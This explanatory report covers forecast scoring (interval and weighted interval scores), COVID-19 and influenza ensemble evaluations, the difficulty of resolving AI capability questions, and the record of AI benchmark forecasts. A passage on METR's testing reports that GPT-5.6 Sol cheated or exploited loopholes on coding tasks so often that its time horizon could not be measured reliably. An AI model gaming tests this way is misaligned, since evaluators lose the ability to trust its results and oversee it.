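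The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Moving the upper end from 200 to 201 adds one point for width but removes ten penalty points if the outcome is above 201, so it improves the expected score as long as the forecaster thinks the chance of a higher outcome is more than 10%. The best upper end is therefore the forecaster's own 90% quantile, and the same reasoning puts the lower end at the 10% quantile. A smaller factor would encourage teams to submit narrower intervals than they believed, and a larger one would encourage wider intervals.

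To use everything a team submitted, the Hub combines the median and 11 intervals in the weighted interval score (WIS):

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] ÷ (K + ½)

In this formula, y is the outcome, m is the median, K is the number of intervals and ISₖ is the interval score of the kth interval. Multiplying by α/2 cancels the 2/α in the penalty, so a miss counts as the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. It also reduces the width term to 1% of the width for a 98% interval and 45% for a 10% interval. With these weights, the WIS approximates the continuous ranked probability score.

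Suppose the team also gave a median of 150 and a 50% interval of 130 to 170. With 260 deaths, the median contributes 0.5 × 110 = 55, the 50% interval 0.25 × (40 + 4 × 90) = 100, and the 80% interval 0.1 × 700 = 70. The sum is 225, and dividing it by 2.5 gives a WIS of 90 deaths. A team that submitted only the number 150 would score 110, the size of its error.

That WIS of 90 deaths can be split into 8 from the width of the intervals and 82 from underprediction. If the state had reported 150 deaths, the WIS would have been 8, all from interval width. The split lets analysts distinguish a model with needlessly wide intervals from one that keeps forecasting too low, even if both have the same total score.

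Bracher and colleagues show how the WIS can disagree with the log score. In their example, one forecast centers on 60 hospital beds and a somewhat narrower one centers on 80, but 190 patients need beds. The first forecast gets the better log score because its wider spread gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The second gets the better WIS (88 versus 104, where lower is better) because it was closer to 190. The second was arguably more useful for planning, since a hospital that prepared for its 95% quantile would have had 128 beds, compared with 118 under the first.

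### Forecasts of deaths

Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models, including the Hub's own two, on forecasts from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The models covered different weeks and places, so the researchers compared them on the forecasts they had in common and gave each a relative weighted interval score (WIS), with the baseline model set to 1.

The ensemble had the best relative WIS, 0.61, which means 39% less error than the baseline. Of the teams' 26 models, 17 beat the baseline, and the worst had more than three times its error. Most of the models were also overconfident. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, but three models' intervals contained it only about a third of the time.

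Combining dozens of forecasts seldom gives an extreme result, so the ensemble was rarely far off, but it also produced the best forecast less often than any other model. It was the only model to rank in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts and the only one to beat the baseline in every location.

Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. Two teams consistently forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error at that range was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week, mainly because their forecasts made too little allowance for new waves. (The study's abstract gives "three to five times".) The baseline, which assumed no change, also got worse quickly at longer ranges. Only 11 models had a lower average error than the baseline at one week, while 19 did at four weeks, so the four-week forecasts were more of an improvement on the baseline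 despite their larger error.

The models generally forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. Ranking the models only on turning points would test them when hospitals most need a warning, but Cramer and colleagues caution that it could favor a model that regularly predicts extreme changes, because the ranking would leave out the weeks when those changes didn't happen.

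### The withdrawal of case forecasts

People test positive before they die, so a good forecast of cases would give an earlier warning than a forecast of deaths. The CDC began posting the ensemble's case forecasts on August 6, 2020, and stopped in December 2021. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams submitted over roughly this period, about 97% of them for individual counties.

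Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did for the country as a whole. Lopez and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that most case forecasts outperformed the baseline. Skill was generally lower for small counties than for large ones, and lower for states than for the nation. It was worst when cases were rising or falling fast. The baseline predicts no change, so its median is bound to be wrong during a wave, yet it beat many teams at those times. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wide prediction intervals.

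In November 2020, as the first winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals for the following week contained fewer than half of the outcomes in states and territories. Similar failures occurred in later surges. Lopez and colleagues, several of whom worked at CDC, say the agency stopped posting the forecasts because of these repeated periods of low coverage. They mention no threshold for the decision, and CDC kept publishing for about 13 months after the November failure. The last forecasts it posted, as the Omicron variant spread, had the worst WIS of the whole period. In most places, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every forecast horizon. CDC stopped before it could have seen most of those results, because the forecasts looked up to four weeks ahead.

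Death forecasts did better largely because recent case counts predict coming deaths well, while case forecasters have no comparable signal. Data from internet searches, medical claims and online surveys have improved case forecasts only modestly, according to Lopez and colleagues, and results with wastewater data have been mixed.

### Weighting models by past success

Teams kept sending case forecasts to the Hub after CDC stopped posting them. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) used those forecasts to test whether an ensemble improves when models with better records are given more weight.

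An untrained ensemble gives every model the same weight. The Hub first took the mean of the models' forecasts at each quantile, then switched to the median in July 2020 because a single extreme forecast can distort the mean. If five models forecast 90, 100, 110, 120 and 5,000 deaths, the mean is 1,084 and the median is 110.

A trained ensemble uses the models' recent scores. The main version took the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and gave each a weight proportional to

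exp(−θ × relative WIS).

If θ is 0, all models get equal weight. If it is 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.6 gets about seven times the weight of one that matches the baseline. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over the preceding weeks.

In tests up to the end of April 2021, training improved forecasts of both cases and deaths. The researchers then stopped changing their methods and scored them on new forecasts until March 2022. Training still improved death forecasts, beating the equally weighted median in nearly every week, but it made case forecasts worse.

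The case ensemble had relied heavily on the model LNQ-ens1, and when that model's submissions stopped in June 2021, the weight shifted to Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to wane, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. A similar thing happened in January 2022 with JHUAPL-Bucky, which predicted the rise of Omicron and then overshot near the peak. Both times, the ensemble raised the model's weight just as its performance got much worse.

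By contrast, Karlen-pypm was among the most dependable models for deaths throughout, so a good record on one target was a poor guide to performance on another, even for the same disease and team. LNQ-ens1 outperformed all the other models on cases by most measures, but its record is hard to compare with theirs because it left before the Delta and Omicron waves, which worsened their scores the most.

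The Hub adopted the trained ensemble for deaths in November 2021. Two months later it capped each model's weight at 30%, after a retrospective test showed that a cap of 20–30% would have greatly reduced the error for cases. In Europe, training made the forecasts worse for both cases and deaths. About half of the models there covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best left some countries with very few forecasts to combine.

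### Three kinds of retirement

An agency unhappy with a forecast can exclude the model that produced it, give that model less weight, or withdraw the target, meaning it stops issuing forecasts of that quantity from any model.

Excluding a model makes sense when it is consistently inaccurate, or when its forecasts are incomplete or impossible, such as a negative number of deaths. The Hub automatically rejected incomplete and impossible forecasts. Excluding models for poor accuracy helps less than one might expect if the ensemble is a median. In the five-model example above, dropping the forecast of 5,000 moves the median only from 110 to 105. Exclusion can also remove the one model that is right, since an epidemic can grow exponentially while most models predict that it will level off. Ray and colleagues found occasions when only one or two models had predicted such growth. An agency that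 dropped JHUAPL-Bucky because its death forecasts up to October 2021 had scored slightly worse than the baseline would have lost one of the few models that predicted the Omicron wave of cases. Keeping such a model does little for a median ensemble, though, because a median largely ignores a lone correct forecast.

Down-weighting a model is easier to reverse than dropping it, because the model stays in the archive, its record keeps growing, and its weight can recover. But the weights are only useful if the models that did well recently keep doing well. When the ranking changes every few weeks, equal weights are safer, because estimated weights mostly reflect conditions that have already passed.

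Withdrawing a forecast target is the right response when changing the models wouldn't help. This was true of cases, because when the best forecasts failed, many of the others did even worse. A weather service usually has a replacement ready when it shuts down a model, but CDC had none for the case ensemble, so it advised people to look at several indicators together. The Hub kept collecting case forecasts, so researchers could still study what had gone wrong.

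### Influenza forecasts since the pandemic

CDC runs a similar project for influenza, FluSight, in which teams forecast weekly hospital admissions. Across the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons, only six of 23 models beat the baseline (*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021-22 and 2022-23 seasons*). In 2023–24, the baseline beat only nine of 28 models, and the FluSight ensemble, an equally weighted median, beat all but one (CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*). The sets of models differed, so better modeling may not explain the whole change.

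*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) ranks the ensemble less favorably, placing it eighth of 32 for the same season and 20th of 42 for 2024–25. One likely reason is that the two evaluations measured error on different scales. CDC scored the logarithm of admissions, so a forecast that was 20% too high counted about the same in Wyoming as in Texas. The 2026 study added up errors in the number of admissions, which gives most of the influence to large states and peak weeks. The study's own model ranked above the ensemble in both seasons, but the researchers generated its forecasts retrospectively.

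The 2024–25 season was unusually difficult to forecast. Admissions rose late, peaked twice and exceeded 50,000 in a week, while neither of the previous two seasons reached 30,000 (*Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, 2026). The share of outcomes inside the ensemble's 90% intervals fell from 86% to 76%.

Researchers at CDC and UMass Amherst have since repeated the comparison of trained and untrained ensembles for influenza. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tried six trained versions on three seasons. In the table, the untrained median scores 1 and lower is better:

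| Ensemble (weeks of training) | National, 2022–23 | National, 2023–24 | National, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained median (2) | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Trained median (4) | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Trained median (6) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Trained mean (2) | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
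| Trained mean (4) | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Trained mean (6) | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Baseline | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 1.37 | 1.35 | 1.66 |

In every column, at least one of the six trained versions beats the untrained median. This is weak evidence for training, because CDC would have had to pick the right version before the season. The six-week median beat the untrained median in the first two seasons but did worse in the third. The two-week mean was the best national forecast in 2024–25, but two years earlier it was far worse than the baseline. The most promising result in the table is that training over two weeks improved state forecasts in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the untrained median may remain the better choice until a trained version performs more consistently.

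The median ensemble's intervals tend to be too narrow when the models disagree. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (2026) compares it, over two influenza seasons, with an ensemble that mixes the models' whole probability distributions, so its intervals widen when they disagree. The mixture's 95% intervals contained 96% of outcomes, against 81% for the median, and its relative WIS was better (0.73 against 0.80). Three individual models scored slightly better than either ensemble, though nobody could have been sure beforehand which ones would.

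CDC also compares its broader outlook for the respiratory virus season with what happened. But it says the 2024–25 outlook offered scenarios and was not a forecast (*2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*), so the comparison adds little to CDC's forecasting record. CDC has kept publishing its influenza ensemble despite the ensemble's trouble with turning points. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025), which drew on 34 forecasts from 29 groups, warns that the ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes.

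## Why are questions about AI hard to resolve?

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub could score forecasts of deaths because Johns Hopkins University counted deaths in much the same way from week to week. AI forecasters seldom have such a consistent source of data. By the time a question comes due, the test it depends on may have ended or changed, and two careful runs of the same test may give opposite answers to the question.

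### Conditions that age

On January 18, 2020, a Metaculus user called Anthony asked when the first general AI system would arrive. An early version of the question, titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, set four conditions for "an artificial general intelligence". The title later changed to *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), but the conditions stayed the same, so both titles describe the same event. By October 2025, the question had about 1,700 forecasters, whose combined estimate was October 17, 2027.

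A single "unified" system has to meet all four conditions, so a developer can't qualify by combining four specialist programs. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees during a video game.

| Condition | Can anyone still run the test? | What is unclear now |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Only by staging a substitute, since the contest has ended | How expert and how hostile the judges must be |
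| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande | Yes | Whether the system saw the answers in training |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the math section of an SAT from about 2015–2020, working from images, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Yes, using old papers | What the training data contained |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Yes | Whether written walkthroughs in the training data count as play |

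In a Turing test, judges question a hidden person and a hidden program and try to tell which is which. Winograd schemas are sentences with a pronoun that readers can interpret only if they know something about the world.

The Loebner condition was already out of date when the question opened. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* describes the format of the finals up to 2018. In each of four rounds, four judges each questioned one program and one person at a time for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half of the judges to win silver. In September 2019, four months before Anthony posted the question, the organizers dropped the panel and let the public judge. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) describes that contest, the last one held, as part of an outreach event that also had chatbot workshops for schoolchildren.

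A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), opened two years after the last contest. Five forecasters gave a median of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" about a month later. Anthony's question could stay open because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win.

But that wording leaves someone to decide what a substitute test should look like. Metaculus administrators have said they interpret it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that this makes it the hardest of the four conditions, because judges can look for a weak point and keep testing it. The system may also have to hide what it knows, since instantly giving the exact population of Norway would make it seem less human. A system could therefore fail because it is too capable, or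 because its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, that three of the four conditions had been met and only the Atari game remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single model to meet all the conditions. A newer model could presumably repeat the Winograd and SAT results, but the SAT result counts only if fewer than ten SAT exams were in the training data, which outsiders can't check. Mollick also called the Turing test "weak", which doesn't fit the administrators' reading.

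The question can currently resolve if somebody demonstrates a system that meets all four conditions, or if its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it would. A company can therefore settle the question with an announcement about its own product. A demonstration requires somebody to stage a long Turing test and train a system on an old video game, which few people have much reason to do. So the forecast is partly about when somebody will make the effort, and the question could resolve years after the first system that could have passed.

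### Yardsticks that disappear

In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people made forecasts for 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion from "medium" to "high" in its preparedness framework, a document that classifies the dangers its models could pose. The median forecast was a 40% chance. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyze the survey, OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, and the question was resolved as "N/A".

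Read literally, the question's answer was No, because OpenAI never raised the rating. A forecaster who had said 10% would have received an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even if AI systems had become far more persuasive during the year. Annulling the question avoided rewarding forecasters for an editorial decision, but it left no evidence about whether they had been right about persuasion. The question depended entirely on OpenAI, which built the models, rated them and could rewrite the rating system.

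A different problem arose when OpenAI withdrew its support for a coding benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from real projects, with automatic tests that check each solution. Participants in the same survey expected the best score at the end of 2025 to be 88%, and it was 80.9%. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

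That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty problems were holding scores near 80%, partly because other analyses put the error rate at 5–10%. It also noted that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. OpenAI's figure makes the explanation more plausible, but it doesn't set a firm ceiling of 84%, because a model can still pass a faulty test if it produces or remembers a solution the test accepts. Still, forecasters who predicted 88% may have misjudged the tests as much as the models.

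Unlike the persuasion question, the SWE-bench question has an answer, and anyone who still has the benchmark can produce new scores. A question with a later deadline could therefore be easy to resolve but provide very little information about coding ability.

### Yardsticks that change scale

Organizations also revise their tests and keep the old name. METR, whose time horizon the first section introduced, replaced version 1.0 of its task collection with version 1.1. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the horizons of seven systems that METR had measured on both, using the equation

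log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon).

If β is 1, the revision multiplies every horizon by the same factor, and the growth rate stays the same. Costa estimates β at 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that value, a system whose horizon is twice another's on the old tasks has a horizon about 2.3 times the other's on the new ones. Horizons that doubled every six months on version 1.0 would double about every five months on version 1.1 without any change in the AI systems. A question about whether the doubling time will fall below a certain number could resolve Yes because of the revision.

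Seven systems are enough to reject the assumption that the versions are interchangeable, but too few to use 1.206 as a conversion factor between them. Leaving out one system at a time moves the estimate between 1.126 and 1.275, and the confidence interval only just excludes 1. Costa calculates that a sample like this has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%, and that detecting a difference of 10% would take about 31 systems. When a small sample shows a difference, the estimate also tends to be too large. The regression treats the old horizons as exact, though METR's measurements have errors.

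The choice of scale also affects the result. Costa made a similar comparison for six systems on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 after one common transformation of the scores, 1.312 with the raw percentages and 1.984 with their logarithms. For the same data, the first slope suggests a simple shift and the last a drastic stretching. Costa treats this as a stress test because MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options.

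Costa set out to forecast AI milestones, found that the public data could not support the analysis, and audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems and evidence up to August 12, 2026. It has estimates of the computing power used in training for 43 systems and METR time horizons for 26. Only seven systems, all closed, have both, so a forecast of time horizons from computing power would rest on seven data points. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate.

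Costa also counted 71 quantitative results in the record and found that 52 of them, or 73.2%, came from METR. METR reported horizons at both 50% and 80% success for 26 systems, which would account for all 52. Counting each system once would give 26 results out of 45, or 58%. Costa also picked many of the systems in order to study computing power and capability, so the percentage is a poor guide to AI testing as a whole. Still, METR's results share tasks and methods, so a mistake in its procedure could affect many of them at once. This makes them much weaker evidence than results from 52 independent laboratories would be.

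### Two scores from one test

Even on a fixed set of tasks, a model can get different scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games in which players must work out the rules and the goal for themselves. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it information, sends its moves back to the game and determines what it can remember. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's model had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

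With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
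| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At the "high" level, scores with the two harnesses differ by 45 percentage points. More effort raised scores a lot with the Standard harness but barely changed them with the other.

Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score shows what this model can do with more help from the surrounding software. But a question asking whether any AI system would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026 would have two answers. Naming ARC Prize as the resolution source wouldn't help, because ARC Prize published both scores.

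METR had a harder problem with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate of cheating it detected was higher than for any public model it had tested with the same type of harness (METR, 2026). METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks and normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Under that rule, Sol's 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval that R&D World reports as 13 to 11,400 hours.

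If time horizons double every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could have done honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removed much of the evidence on the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

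A question that followed METR's standard rule would use 11.3 hours. But METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement, so the question would also need a rule for results that the source publishes but does not consider robust. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation.

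### Asking people to decide

Forecasting platforms can refer such problems to a resolution council, a panel with the authority to decide the answer. Anthony's question has a small version of one. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses "in good faith" decide by majority vote. He might choose the experts after the dispute has begun. The question also has no provision for replacing him, although it is scheduled to close on January 1, 2200.

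For a better panel, the platform names the members and substitutes before forecasting begins. Members don't forecast on the question themselves, and they publish the reasons for their votes. Such a panel can handle events the question writer didn't foresee, such as a company deleting a risk category. But it takes time and money, and forecasters have to predict how its members will vote. Someone who thinks a system will deserve a Yes but expects a skeptical panel should lower their forecast.

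On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, people buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as a probability. Its market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* followed a bet between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, with a deadline at the end of 2025. Traders discussed whether a model could qualify by solving the problems of a past Olympiad. One thought Yudkowsky might accept this because he had spoken of the "technical capability" existing by the end of 2025. Another replied that the decision was up to the two bettors, but thought such a test was fair if the model had not seen the problems, and noted that a Metaculus question about a programming Olympiad allowed it.

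Traders who agreed completely about AI could still have made opposite bets, because they disagreed about what Christiano and Yudkowsky had meant. This disagreement became less important when AI models reached gold level on the 2025 Olympiad itself, as *Hurtling through 2026* reports. Naming the two judges had still been useful, since everyone knew whose answer would count.

Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was less specific. Its title came from Anthony's question, but it would resolve Yes only if "industry experts" agreed that the milestone had been reached. The rule doesn't specify who the experts are or how many have to agree. One trader said they were interested in betting but couldn't accept the rule because they thought industry experts were biased.

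Question writers sometimes make themselves the judge. *Hurtling through 2026* forecasts whether AI could write a text adventure that its author would consider as good as an existing game, *Counterfeit Monkey*. The author can answer this easily and outsiders can't, so the question fails the last of the record criteria. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* uses its creator's opinion only as a last resort. If no AI system beats the community and no negative result appears in the last quarter of 2025, the market resolves to the creator's probability that one person could build such a system in four months from an existing AI. If that probability is 60%, each Yes share pays 60% of its full value, so a trader who expects the market to resolve this way is forecasting the creator's opinion. The creator promised not to trade.

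Judges have less to decide if the question describes the test itself. A later Metaculus question with a higher bar specifies a two-hour adversarial conversation in which participants can send text, images and audio, instead of referring to the Loebner Prize. Someone still has to organize the conversation, but the test doesn't depend on a particular contest continuing to run. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies the Metaculus question.

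### Fallback sources and annulment

The persuasion question could have named a fallback source, such as a panel that applied OpenAI's old definition to published research. But two sources rarely measure exactly the same thing. Costa's comparison implies that a threshold of, for example, 50 hours on METR's old tasks may correspond to a different number on the new ones. So the question writer needs to set a threshold for each source, or use the fallback only if it runs the original test.

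Annulling a question is the easiest remedy, but it changes what the forecast means. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a company will raise a risk rating, a 50% chance that it will leave the rating alone, and a 20% chance that it will delete the category, which would annul the question. Only the first two outcomes count, so the best forecast is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. A reader who takes 37.5% as the chance that the company will raise the rating will overestimate that chance.

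Annulled questions may also differ from the rest. Organizations often replace a benchmark because AI systems have come close to the maximum score, so annulling every question about a replaced benchmark could remove many of the cases in which progress was fastest. Forecasters who expected slow progress would then look better than they should. A platform can help by listing annulled questions with their final forecasts and the reasons they were annulled, so that readers can check whether the omissions favor one group of forecasters.

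The rules should also state in advance what triggers annulment. If the platform decides this only after the outcome is known, forecasters who did badly have good reason to argue that the wording was defective.

### Rewriting a question

Here is a question that looks precise and isn't: "Will an AI system score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by December 31, 2027?" It has a deadline and a number, but GPT-6 Astra has already passed the threshold with one harness and missed it with the other. This version is harder to break:

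"By December 31, 2027, will a single AI system score at least 90% on the Semi-Private games of ARC-AGI-3, using ARC Prize's Standard harness, with the games, scoring rules and harness all as they stood on October 1, 2026?"

1. ARC Prize's published results decide the answer. Any level of reasoning effort and any cost are allowed, and the highest eligible score counts.

2. An attempt that ARC Prize judges to be cheating counts as a failure. A score does not count if ARC Prize publishes it but calls it unreliable.

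3. If ARC Prize changes the games, the scoring rules or the harness, only results from the October 2026 versions count.

4. If ARC Prize stops running those versions, evaluator E, who has agreed in advance to keep a working copy, tests the newest available model from each of three named companies in December 2027.

5. The question resolves Yes as soon as an eligible score reaches 90%. It resolves No if none does by the deadline and ARC Prize or evaluator E has published an eligible score for at least one model released in 2027. Otherwise, the platform annuls it.

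6. Three named people, who neither forecast on the question nor work for an AI company, settle disputes by majority vote and publish their reasons within 30 days. The platform names two substitutes in advance.

Under these rules, Astra's 62.7% is eligible but its 99.9% is not, so the question stays open. A new edition of ARC-AGI-3 would not change the threshold, and if ARC Prize stopped scoring models on the old one, evaluator E would provide the scores. If a future model cheated as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, forecasters would know beforehand how its attempts would count.

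To resolve the rewritten question, evaluator E needs money, access to unpublished games and a reason to maintain old software for more than a year. The question is also narrower. Someone who predicted that AI would master these games could argue, with some justification, that Astra's 99.9% shows it already has. Asking a second question with the Provider Adapter harness and publishing both answers together would address this.

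## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Most of the AI capability forecasts that have come due concern benchmark scores. One well-documented series began in August 2021, when the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts on Hypermind, a platform where people compete for prizes. Between 60 and 70 participants forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30, 2022, and by the same date in each of the next three years. Steinhardt graded the first round in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022):

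| Benchmark | Content | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from math contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognizing images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. MATH was the bigger surprise. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected 12.7%, but a language model called Minerva reached 50.3%. Its developers published that result on the day the forecasts came due. If they had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been a slight overestimate. The forecasts for the next two years would still have been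 far too low, at 21% for 2023 and 31% for 2024.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Prizes averaged about $80 a person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited the width of the intervals they could submit. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was a 40% chance that wider intervals would have fixed his MMLU forecast, but only about a 10% chance for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast for 2026, with no limit on the intervals. It gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would exceed 50.3% even by then. So the progress on MATH surprised even skilled forecasters with adequate pay and software.

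In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which he graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly more progress. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. Metaculus forecasters did about as well on both benchmarks. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, since combining two existing systems ought to produce 74.2%.

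He had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements he listed did occur, but he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts in a 2022 tournament, then the tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. This ranking deserves caution because he was judging himself, and on only two questions. The tournament also had not asked about 2023, so he judged its participants by comparing their 2024 forecasts with those of Metaculus.

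### The 2022 tournament

The tournament now has results of its own. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-range questions, and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, including four on what AI systems could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group gave to the outcomes:

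| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The probability given for a test score is presumably the chance of a result at least as high as the actual one. A calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with an average of 50%. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY therefore means that the result barely surprised them. Even a calibrated forecaster would give a figure of 25% or less one time in four.

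If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would assign them an average probability as low as the experts' 24.6% about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about once in a thousand times. The real chances are higher because progress in language models drove all four outcomes. Bad luck could explain much of the experts' record, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' record.

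In his second post, Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better than the superforecasters simply because they heard about Minerva's 50.3% score on MATH in time. That result came out close to the deadline for the first round, in which the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. They later raised their forecasts.

The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

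Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The result is therefore weak evidence about AI forecasts in particular. "No change" would have been a very poor forecast for the MATH benchmark, but the 38 questions also covered nuclear weapons and bioweapons, where it is usually accurate.

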